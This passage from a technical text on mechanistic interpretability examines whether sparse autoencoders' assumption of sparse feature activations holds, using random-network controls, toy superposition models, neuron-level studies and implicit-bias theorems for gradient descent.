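Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are based on the assumption that each activation vector in the network being studied is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. Training forces an SAE's code to be sparse whether or not this assumption is true, so testing it requires measuring how well the code reconstructs the activations and comparing the result with a control.

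### The premise as a model

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write the assumption as a model of how activations arise. In the simplest case, where every feature is a single direction, the activation vector for one input is

$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i d_i, \qquad p_i = \Pr[a_i \neq 0] \ll 1.$$

As before, the $d_i$ form the dictionary and the $a_i$ form the code of one input. The new term $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is present.

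An average input contains $\sum_i p_i$ features, which can be large even if every feature is rare. For example, if there are a million features and each is present on one input in a thousand, an average input contains 1,000 of them. The compressed-sensing result from the previous section, which gave the number of examples needed to find a sparse weight vector, also applies here. Ignoring constant factors, we need about $k \log(N/k)$ dimensions to work out which $k$ of $N$ features are active. For $k = 1{,}000$ this is about 6,900, more than the 4,096 dimensions of a typical mid-sized language model. If each feature is present on one input in ten thousand, $k$ is 100 and about 920 dimensions are enough. So the number of features active at once has to be small relative to the width of the layer.

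Researchers adopted this model because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) argued from such polysemanticity that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Superposition could explain why this happens, since a network with more features than neurons has to use some neurons for several features. SAEs are meant to recover the directions that correspond to these features.

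### From sparse coding to the autoencoder

The method descends from sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996 to explain the visual cortex. They showed that the response patterns of its simple cells could result from representing images with a small number of active elements at a time. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, state the problem as

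$$\min_{D,\; a \ge 0} \; \sum_{y} \|y - Da\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary directions, with length at most 1, and every $y$ has its own code $a$. The first term measures the reconstruction error and the second penalizes large codes. For a fixed dictionary, finding one code is a lasso problem with nonnegative coefficients. The code takes the place of the weight vector, and each activation vector poses a new problem with its own solution.

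Solving an optimization problem for every input is slow. An SAE instead computes the code with a single layer:

$$\hat a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e\, y + b_e), \qquad \hat y = D \hat a + b_d.$$

The entries of $\hat a$ are called the SAE's latents, to distinguish what the SAE finds from the features of the network. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues describe the standard training method in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Researchers collect activations from one place in a trained language model and use gradient descent to minimize $\|y - \hat y\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\hat a\|_1$. They keep the columns of $D$ at length 1 because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking $\hat a$ and lengthening the columns, without making $\hat a$ sparser.

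The penalty produces zeros, but it also makes the remaining coefficients too small. Suppose only one direction is present, with true coefficient $a$. The loss $(a - \hat a)^2 + \lambda \hat a$ is lowest at $\hat a = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the SAE estimates a coefficient of 1 as 0.8 and sets every coefficient below 0.2 to zero. This underestimate, known as shrinkage, is one reason researchers developed other ways of imposing sparsity. In the table, $v = W_e y + b_e$ is the encoder's output before the nonlinearity.

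| Type of SAE | Code | What controls L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, v_i)$ | The strength of the $\ell_1$ penalty |
| TopK | The $k$ largest entries of $v$; all others become 0 | The chosen $k$ |
| JumpReLU | $v_i$ if it exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, otherwise 0 | The strength of a penalty on L0 itself |

L0 changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. JumpReLU SAEs use an approximate gradient during training instead. TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty.

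The choice of activation function also affects which features an SAE can find. Hindupur and colleagues show that ReLU and JumpReLU latents can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. A TopK SAE can separate concepts by angle, but it gives every input the same number of latents, which works poorly if some concepts need more dimensions than others.

### Why a low L0 is not evidence

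An SAE can reach a low L0 on data with no sparse structure. The 100 independent Gaussian features from the first section are all active on every input. An SAE with 200 latents, two per axis pointing in opposite directions, and encoder biases of $-\lambda/2$ computes the best possible code for its dictionary under the $\ell_1$ penalty. The table compares its results on this data and on sparse data, where each of the 100 features is present on only 3% of inputs, with Gaussian values large enough to keep its variance at 1. It shows the average L0 and the explained variance, the share of the data's variance that the reconstruction captures.

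| Penalty $\lambda$ | Dense data: L0 | Dense data: explained variance | Sparse data: L0 | Sparse data: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7 | 48% | 2.6 | 97% |
| 4 | 4.6 | 8% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.5% | 1.8 | 80% |

With $\lambda = 4$, only about 2% of the latents are active on dense data, but the reconstruction misses 92% of the variance, so a low L0 alone is not evidence that the data has sparse features. L0 is even less informative for a TopK SAE, because $k$ sets it to the same value for both datasets. Evidence for the premise therefore has to come from comparing how well an SAE reconstructs activations at a given L0 with how well it reconstructs activations known to lack sparse structure.

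L0 also depends on the design of the SAE. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used separate steps to select which latents are active and to estimate their size, and applied the penalty only to the selection step. In typical settings, these "gated" SAEs needed half as many active latents as standard ones for a comparable reconstruction. Both kinds of SAE were trained on the same language models, so the drop in L0 cannot reflect a change in the models' features.

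Besides explained variance, researchers use loss recovered to measure how well an SAE reconstructs activations. They replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, record how much worse the model predicts text, and compare this with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. Loss recovered gives more weight to errors that affect the model's output.

### Latents that fire more or less often than the features

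Even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents may fire less often than the features they represent occur. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, a simple multidimensional feature. Language models appear to represent the days of the week on such a circle. The feature is present on every input, but each latent fires only on one arc of the circle. Adding latents shortens the arcs and lowers the loss, and this improvement can continue until there are dozens of latents.

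In a simulation where the most common feature behaved like this, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The researchers don't know whether SAEs trained on real networks have this problem. When they also varied the points' distance from the center, adding latents soon stopped helping.

A hierarchy among features can also make the code sparser than the underlying features. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" with orthogonal unit directions. An input about a dog contains both, so the true code has two entries of 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 2. A single latent along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a coefficient of $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. The penalty therefore favors this code, in which the "animal" latent is inactive on dogs. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in an optimal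 dictionary, no latent is active only when another is active. This explains why larger SAEs tend to split a broad concept into narrower ones, such as base64 text into its digits and its letters.

Some latents in real SAEs fire on a large share of inputs, often in pairs that point in opposite directions. Dorrell explains these pairs with an example in which the data lie along a single line, $y = a\,d$, with $a$ spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. Latents can't be negative, so a single latent needs a decoder bias of $-d$ to cover the whole range, and its average activation is $1$. A pair of latents along $d$ and $-d$, with no bias, reconstructs the data just as well with an average total activation of $1/2$. The penalty is therefore lower for the pair, and each of its latents fires on half the inputs.

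In this model, the pair represents one feature that is always present. If the dense latents of real SAEs have the same cause, the assumption that $p_i$ is far below 1 fails for those directions, though the rest of the dictionary could still be sparse.

### Random networks as a control

We know which data are dense in the numerical example above, but for a language model we need a control, such as a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew all the weights from Gaussians that matched the mean and variance of each trained matrix. In another, they redrew all the weights except the token embeddings, the vectors that represent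 each token at the input. A third version was the model before its first training step.

Each SAE had $k$ set to 32 and 64 times as many latents as the activations have dimensions. At the largest size, 32 of 262,144 latents are active, or 0.012%. This percentage is the same for trained and random networks, which is another example of how little can be learned from L0.

Heap and colleagues also tested a control without sparse structure in its input. They ran the trained model on Gaussian noise, drawing a new vector for every token, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared. The SAEs often explained far less variance for this control than for the other versions. Their errors also grew from layer to layer, while the errors for the other versions shrank. The SAEs explained broadly similar amounts of variance for the randomized and trained models.

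The latents' interpretability scores followed a similar pattern. One language model writes a description of a latent from examples of text that activate it, and a model then uses the description to judge whether marked tokens activate the latent. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the noise control scored near chance, while the scores for the trained and randomized models were hard to tell apart. The gap between them was wider for small models.

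The noise control supports the premise, because 32 directions capture a language model's activations better when it reads text than when it reads noise. But the randomized models show that this structure need not come from training. The text itself is a likely source. Each token's embedding is one of about 50,000 vectors, so it amounts to a one-hot code compressed into at most 4,096 dimensions in these models. This is superposition with a single active feature, and it exists even if the embeddings are random. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve the sparse structure of their input or even add to it. They give toy examples of both but leave the cause open.

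Training changes which latents an SAE finds. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread was wider in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract features. In randomized models, most latents in every layer responded to only one token or a few.

Tests with labeled data also distinguish trained networks from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for SAEs, compares SAEs from the trained one-billion-parameter Pythia model with SAEs from a random version of it. Those from the trained model did much better on most tests that use labels, such as predicting a property of the text from a few latents. Part of the difference comes from the networks themselves, since a classifier with access to the full activations reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

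*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomizes the SAE rather than the network, comparing fully trained SAEs with ones whose directions stay at or near their random starting values. SAEs whose directions stayed near those values explained as much variance as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and only 6% less than fully trained SAEs of their own type. A good reconstruction at a low L0 is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the network uses.

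*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a general problem. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper argues that researchers should test every explanation of a network against explicit alternatives, because several common methods also produce plausible explanations of random networks.

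### The toy model of superposition

In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced a small model that has become the standard illustration of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The model can do this if the features are sparse. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values, each nonzero with probability $p$, independently of the others. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $d$ numbers, $h = Wx$, with $d$ much smaller than $n$. The model's reconstruction of the list is $\phi(W^\top h)$, where $\phi$ is a nonlinear function. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions.

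The experimenter sets $p$ before training, so training does not affect how sparse the features are. Training adjusts only $W$, which determines how many features the model stores and how much their directions overlap.

A case with two features and one dimension shows why sparsity matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare decoders. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and the model stores $h = x_1 - x_2$. It can then rebuild $x_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. Both are correct unless both features are 1, in which case they cancel. This happens with probability $p^2$, and each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the unexplained share of the variance is $p/(1-p)$, which shrinks as the features become sparser.

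| Probability $p$ | Unexplained variance with ReLU | Unexplained variance with the best linear decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 11% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50% |

The ReLU helps because it removes the negative signal that each feature leaves in the other's reconstruction. A linear decoder can't do this, so it gains nothing from sparsity.

In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) prove how much superposition can help in larger models. They take $\phi(t) = t^m$ for an odd power $m$ and measure the model's reduction in squared error relative to an all-zero output. If the feature directions are at right angles, the model can store at most $d$ features, and the reduction is at most of order $pd$. If the directions may overlap, the best $W$ achieves a reduction of order $pd^m$, as long as $p \le d^{-m}$. The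 theorem requires a sufficiently large $d$ and more than $d^m$ features.

One experiment used $n = 6{,}000$ features, $d = 10$ dimensions and $m = 3$. The threshold $d^{-m}$ is then 0.001, and at that threshold an input has six active features on average. The formulas give overlapping directions an advantage of order $d^{m-1} = 100$, as if ten dimensions could hold about 1,000 features instead of ten. The constants in the theorem are unknown, so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. In the experiments, the reduction grew in proportion to $p$ when $p$ was small, as the theorem predicts.

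For larger $p$ the upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the exact benefit is unknown. At $p = 1$, where every feature is always active, the benefit is at most a constant factor if the feature values have a well-behaved distribution. The theorem describes the best possible $W$ and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds it.

In the toy model, sparse features can also produce a hidden layer that is dense in the neuron basis. At $p = 0.001$, only about six of the 6,000 features are active, but each active feature affects all ten entries of $h$ unless $W$ contains zeros.

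The results show that if features are sparse, overlapping directions can store more of them. They don't show that a language model's features are sparse, and finding overlapping directions in a model doesn't show this either. Theorems about networks trained on sparse data go further, because the hidden activations in those networks are a result of training.

### Single neurons as features

In late 2026, several studies challenged the reason for abandoning neurons as units of analysis. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons in Inception v1. According to an MIT Technology Review report summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and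 training data the same. In the last layer, almost none of the original network's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since activations in current models can have either sign. About 7% of poles have two related functions, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated study at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable.

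Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A mixture that looks arbitrary may therefore have a traceable history. Cammarata calls the 90% figure preliminary and says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single job.

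The reception was mixed. *Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

A month later, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it promotes the token "John", so its output has a single meaning even though the neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

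Tigges and colleagues tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate enough to be useful. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They still found some polysemantic neurons.

These findings are mainly about what neurons mean, whereas SAEs assume something about how often features are active. A neuron can have a single, clear meaning and still fire on most inputs. Part of the apparent selectivity may also come from the architecture, because in some models a router determines which tokens reach a neuron. inneratom-ai found that neurons in such models look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard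 clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router.

If we treat neurons as the features, the network itself supplies the dictionary and the code. Apart from a possible bias term, the output of a block of neurons is exactly $\sum_j a_j w_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the direction it writes to. There is no reconstruction error and no sparsity penalty, so the sparsity of the activations is something to measure.

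Shi and colleagues define superposition as overlap between feature directions, so it can occur even when each neuron represents only one feature, because neurons can write to overlapping directions. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons that all write to the same 4,096-dimensional residual stream, so at most 4,096 of their output directions can be at right angles to one another. Shi and colleagues also point out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, since rotating the axes can mix features across neurons even if the feature directions are at right angles.

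The neuron code is also much less sparse than a typical SAE code. In the largest Gemma 3 model, inneratom-ai counted roughly 286,000 active neurons per token, or about 4,600 in each of the 62 layers. Each layer's neurons write to a vector of 5,376 dimensions, so the code has almost as many active entries as the vector has dimensions. By the compressed-sensing estimate, that is far too many to recover from the vector alone. Arora and colleagues found neurons as sparse as SAE latents, but they were tracing circuits, which requires only the neurons that matter for a particular output. For the model as a whole, the premise that each activation vector is a sum of a few features remains a claim about learned directions, and evidence that neurons are interpretable doesn't establish it.

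## Why the theorems about weights do not carry over to activations

The theorems about gradient descent and the premise of sparse autoencoders rest on similar mathematics, but the unknown in the theorems is one weight vector that training fits to all the inputs, while the premise involves a separate code for each input. If gradient descent fitted each code separately, in the right form, the $\ell_1$ theorem would imply that the codes are sparse. A network instead computes its activations from weights that all inputs share, so the theorem does not apply to those activations.

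### How training changes an activation

The bias of gradient descent depends on which variables it updates. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that gradient descent on one set of variables can act as mirror descent, a different algorithm, on quantities computed from them. This is why training $\beta$ directly and training $u$ and $v$ lead to different predictors. Activations are also computed from the trained variables, so we have to work out how they change when the weights change.

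Take a network with one hidden ReLU layer, $f(x) = \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$, where neuron $j$ has activation $a_j(x) = \max(0, k_j^\top x)$ and writes to the direction $d_j$. Let $r_i$ be the current error on training input $x_i$. For squared error, gradient flow changes the activation of a neuron that is active on $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{d a_j(x)}{dt} = \sum_{i\,:\,k_j^\top x_i > 0} (d_j^\top r_i)\,(x_i^\top x).$$

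In the diagonal network, a weight grew faster the larger it was, so a few weights could outgrow the rest. Here $a_j(x)$ does not appear on the right-hand side, so being large does not make an activation grow faster. Its growth rate depends on the errors on all the training inputs that activate the neuron, weighted by their similarity to $x$. Suppose two such inputs have length 1 and an inner product of 0.8. A step that corrects the error on one and raises the neuron's activation on that input by 0.10 also raises its activation on the other by 0.08.

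Some self-reinforcement occurs, but it acts on whole neurons. Training also adjusts $d_j$, and a longer $d_j$ makes neuron $j$'s activation change faster on every input. This can give some columns in the first section's table of activations larger values than others without making any row sparse.

### The same equation as a sparse code

The previous example of a regression problem, $\beta_1 + 2\beta_2 = 2$, can also describe a sparse code:

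| | Linear regression | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | One training input | Two feature directions in a one-dimensional space |
| $2$ | The correct output for that input | The activation that one input produces |
| $(\beta_1, \beta_2)$ | Weights shared by all inputs | The code of that one input |
| Many solutions exist when | Weights outnumber training examples | Features outnumber dimensions |

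Suppose the dictionary $(1, 2)$ is fixed and we train the code of this input as $u_i^2 - v_i^2$ from a small starting value. The calculation is the same as before, so the code ends near $(0, 1)$, with one of the two features active. In the last row of the table, the condition for many solutions is superposition.

One dimension is too few to show the active features changing with the input. An activation of 3 gives a code near $(0, 1.5)$, which uses the second feature again because its direction is twice as long. So take three directions of length 1 in a plane: $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Gradient flow from $\alpha = 0.0001$ gives these codes:

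| Activation vector | Code found by gradient flow |
|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1.000,\ 0.000,\ 0.000)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0.000,\ 1.000,\ 0.000)$ |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | $(0.004,\ 0.006,\ 0.993)$ |

Each vector gets a different active feature, which is the kind of activation sparsity that SAEs require. The flow could also have rebuilt the third vector from $d_1$ and $d_2$, but that code has an $\ell_1$ norm of 1.4 instead of 1.

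Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training under Label Noise by Over-parameterization*, trained per-input variables of this kind in a real network, an image classifier whose training data included some wrong labels. They gave every training image its own correction, $s_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$ with one entry per class, and trained the network so that its output plus $s_i$ matched the label. A wrong label needs a correction in only two entries, those for the wrong and right classes, and a correct label needs none.

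The $u$ and $v$ started at around $10^{-8}$, and no penalty kept the corrections small. With 40% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 dataset flipped at random, the network fit only about 60% of the labels, and the corrections accounted for the wrong ones. Its accuracy on test images was 90.1%, compared with 82.7% for standard training. For a simplified linear model, the researchers proved that gradient descent can exactly separate the sparse corruption from the rest of the data.

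The corrections $u$ and $v$ are defined only for the training images. New images don't need them, because the method is designed to produce a network that works without them. An SAE's premise, however, applies to every input the network processes, including inputs outside its training data.

### Why a forward pass does not find these codes

A trained network processes an input by multiplying by fixed weights and applying fixed nonlinear functions, layer by layer. It doesn't start a code near zero and adjust it until the code fits a target. Gradient descent does run during training, but it updates the weights, which all inputs share.

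A network could still compute sparse codes if its weights had suitable values. In the example with three directions, the least-$\ell_1$ code of a vector $(y_1, y_2)$ with nonnegative entries is

$$a_1 = \max\!\left(0,\ y_1 - \tfrac{3}{4}y_2\right), \quad a_2 = \max\!\left(0,\ y_2 - \tfrac{4}{3}y_1\right), \quad a_3 = \min\!\left(\frac{y_1}{0.6}, \frac{y_2}{0.8}\right).$$

A single ReLU neuron can compute either of the first two coefficients but not the third, because its output is a convex function of its input and the minimum of two linear functions is generally concave. Two layers are enough, since $\min(p, q) = p - \max(0, p - q)$. But the $\ell_1$ theorem gives no reason to expect that training will find these weights.

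O'Neill and Klindt prove a general version of this limit for SAEs. They consider codes with at most $K \ge 2$ active features out of $N$, compressed into $M < N$ dimensions in a way that still allows exact recovery. No encoder with a single linear map followed by a nonlinearity can recover all these codes, because the linear map's outputs span at most $M$ dimensions, too few to place every sparse code correctly. They call this shortfall the amortisation gap. So even an SAE, which has a sparsity penalty, does not in general find the code that solving a separate problem for each input would give.

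There is a special case in which the weights do behave like separate variables for each input. Many language models have gated neurons, whose activation is a product of two numbers computed from the input. In a simplified version, $a_j(x) = (p_j^\top x)(q_j^\top x)$. If the training inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, gradient flow with fixed output directions $d_j$ gives

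$$\frac{d(p_j^\top x_k)}{dt} = (d_j^\top r_k)(q_j^\top x_k), \qquad \frac{d(q_j^\top x_k)}{dt} = (d_j^\top r_k)(p_j^\top x_k).$$

These are the equations of a separate two-layer diagonal network for each input $x_k$. If the weights start small enough and training reaches zero error, the $\ell_1$ theorem applies to the neurons' activations on each training input.

Real training doesn't meet these conditions. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 inputs at right angles to one another, and a language model trains on far more tokens than that. When inputs overlap, an update for one changes the activations on the others. Real models also train the output directions and usually pass one of the two factors through a nonlinear function.

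### Training the dictionary and the codes together

So far the dictionary has been fixed, but a network has to learn its feature directions as well as its codes. The simplest model of this is matrix factorization, which approximates a matrix $Y$, whose columns are activation vectors, by a product $DA$. The columns of $D$ are the dictionary's feature directions, and each column of $A$ is the code of one input. Gradient descent trains both matrices.

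For any rotation matrix $Q$,

$$(DQ)(Q^\top A) = DA,$$

so we can rotate all the codes and undo the rotation in the dictionary. Suppose two inputs have the codes $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(-0.71, 0.71)$. Each code now has two active features instead of one, but the product is the same, so the loss is the same too.

Gradient descent does not break the tie. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $DA$, one step is

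$$D \leftarrow D - \eta\, G A^\top, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta\, D^\top G.$$

Starting from $DQ$ and $Q^\top A$ gives the same product and therefore the same $G$. The step then produces the same matrices as the original start would, but rotated by $Q$. The same is true of every later step, so rotating the starting matrices rotates the final ones in the same way. When the entries of each matrix start as independent draws from one Gaussian distribution, all rotated starts are equally likely, and so are all rotations of the final codes. If there are at least two features, the probability that a given nonzero code contains an exact zero is therefore zero.

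*Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues, 2017) shows the same independence for a symmetric product $X = UU^\top$. Under gradient flow, the path of $X$ depends on $X$ and not on which $U$ produced it, so any bias in the solution must be a bias toward certain products.

The argument doesn't cover Adam, which scales the gradient of each entry separately, so rotating the starting point need not rotate the end point in the same way. Adam's result can therefore depend on the choice of axes, but this doesn't imply that Adam favors zeros along them, and the $\ell_\infty$ theorems about Adam mostly suggest the opposite.

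Weight decay doesn't single out sparse codes either. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) studies autoencoders without a nonlinearity. Without a penalty, the decoder can undo any invertible map of the codes. An $\ell_2$ penalty on both weight matrices rules out maps that stretch the codes but still allows every rotation. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the codes changes under rotation. It is 1 for the code $(1, 0)$ and 1.41 for the rotated code $(0.71, 0.71)$. An SAE's sparsity penalty can therefore select a set of directions where the reconstruction error alone can't.

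### The bias toward low rank

When the loss does not fully determine the product $DA$, gradient descent from a small initialization tends toward certain solutions. Gunasekar and colleagues tested this by reconstructing a $50 \times 50$ matrix of rank 2 from 300 measurements. Many full-rank matrices that the factorization could represent also fitted the measurements, but gradient descent still came close to the original. They conjectured that it finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and proved this for measurement matrices that commute.

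If the measurement matrices and the starting point are all diagonal, the nuclear norm result for matrix factorization becomes an $\ell_1$ theorem. The singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its diagonal entries, so its nuclear norm is the $\ell_1$ norm of the diagonal, and its rank is the number of nonzero entries. Low rank is parameter sparsity in this case because the diagonal structure fixes the axes in advance. In a general factorization, the axes are not fixed, and even a rank-1 matrix can have all its entries nonzero.

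Later work described this bias differently but still in terms of low rank. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) compared the solutions found by gradient descent with those of smallest nuclear norm. The two agreed when there were many observations, but in that case the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is known to also have the lowest rank. The paper concluded that the bias is probably toward low rank and only incidentally toward a small nuclear norm.

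Razin and Cohen, in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (2020), gave problems in which every norm of the solution grows without limit while its rank falls toward the minimum. To see how these can conflict, take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} t & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $t$ is unknown. Its nuclear norm is $\sqrt{t^2 + 4}$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, where both singular values are 1. As $t$ grows, the larger singular value approaches $t$ and the smaller one approaches $1/t$, so the matrix gets closer to rank 1 in relative terms while its norm increases.

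Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, then refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture with a counterexample. They showed that, under some assumptions, gradient flow from a vanishingly small start is equivalent to a greedy procedure that looks for the best rank-1 solution and raises the allowed rank by one each time it gets stuck. In a simple case where the whole target matrix is observed, a component of strength $\mu$ appears after about $\ln(1/\alpha)/2\mu$, so the strongest components appear first.

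A low rank limits the codes differently from activation sparsity. If $DA$ has rank $r$, a suitable dictionary leaves at most $r$ entries of each code nonzero. These are the same $r$ entries for every input, so all other columns of the table are zero. Under the premise of SAEs, each input uses only a few features, but the codes may use a very large number overall.

None of this rules out finding sparse factors that are already in the data. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) studies a method that psychologists have used for decades. The method finds a low-dimensional approximation of the data, then chooses the rotation that concentrates each factor's variation in a few large values. Critics objected that every rotation fits equally well, so the choice is arbitrary. Rohe and Zeng point out that this objection holds for independent factors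 only if they are Gaussian, because the joint distribution of other independent factors changes under rotation.

Their theory requires factors with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and any factor that is zero more than five sixths of the time qualifies. In an analysis of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the rotation made the factors approximately sparse. But the sparsity was a property of the articles, and finding it after the fit required a separate criterion.

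### What a ReLU changes

The rotation argument requires that the next layer can undo any rotation. A ReLU between the layers prevents this. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out which linear maps before a nonlinearity have the same effect as some linear map after it. Every invertible map qualifies when there is no nonlinearity, but only reorderings of the neurons and positive rescalings qualify when there is a ReLU.

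For example, a ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the vector clockwise by 45 degrees to $(0, -1.41)$, the ReLU returns $(0, 0)$, and no later linear map can recover the lost information.

Reordering and rescaling never turn a zero into a nonzero number, so the number of neurons active on an input is meaningful in a ReLU layer. The gated layers of current language models also have preferred axes. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), their neurons allow only reordering and rescaling, though the scale factors can also be negative.

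Godfrey and colleagues tested the effect of the ReLU on a small image classifier. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than random reorderings and rescalings. In another experiment, they counted how many units in a larger image network matched human concepts. Rotating the axes lowered this number if the layer ended in a ReLU, but not if it had no activation function.

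The second result matters for SAEs because researchers often train them on the residual stream. The residual stream has no ReLU of its own, so the argument for the neuron axes doesn't directly apply there. Even inside a ReLU layer, an SAE's dictionary can differ from the neuron axes, because a feature may be spread over several neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

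Activations can have preferred axes without tending to be zero along them. Most theorems about implicit bias in ReLU networks are still about weights. Vardi reports that, for a single ReLU neuron trained on squared error, the solution's $\ell_2$ norm is at most twice the smallest possible if gradient flow reaches zero error. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) characterizes the solutions for models with one or two neurons on high-dimensional data and compares them with the least-$\ell_2$ solution. Neither result limits how many neurons in a wide layer fire on an input.

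### What unused neurons imply

One kind of parameter sparsity does limit activations directly. If training leaves only $m$ of a layer's $N$ neurons able to fire, at most $m$ can fire on any input. For example, a neuron never fires if its incoming weights and bias are all zero. Setting only its outgoing weights to zero stops it from affecting the output but not from firing.

The bound does not imply that different inputs activate different subsets of the $m$ remaining neurons. If the inputs and the remaining weights are all positive, they all fire on every input. The bound also applies only to the neuron basis. The outputs of $m$ neurons span at most $m$ dimensions, but these dimensions can hold more than $m$ features in superposition, so an SAE's code could have more than $m$ active entries.

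Some results on implicit bias do point toward using few neurons. Vardi cites a proof that, for training inputs at right angles to one another and certain starting values, a two-layer ReLU network reaches the zero-error solution with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm of all its parameters. Multiplying $k_j$ by a positive number and dividing $d_j$ by it doesn't change the function, and the sum of squares is smallest when the two vectors have equal length. Among networks that compute the same function in this way, the smallest value is

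$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\|k_j\|_2^2 + \|d_j\|_2^2\right) = \sum_j \|k_j\|_2\, \|d_j\|_2.$$

The right-hand side works like an $\ell_1$ norm with one entry per neuron, so minimizing it can leave many neurons at zero. But we can replace one neuron with ten copies, dividing both of its vectors by $\sqrt{10}$ in each copy, without changing the function or the sum. Any input that activated the original neuron now activates all ten copies.

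In the first encoder layer of T5, the bound explains none of the sparsity that Li, You and colleagues observed. Every neuron there fires on some tokens, so $m$ equals $N$ and the bound allows all the neurons to fire at once.

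## Gradient noise and flat minima as causes of sparse activations

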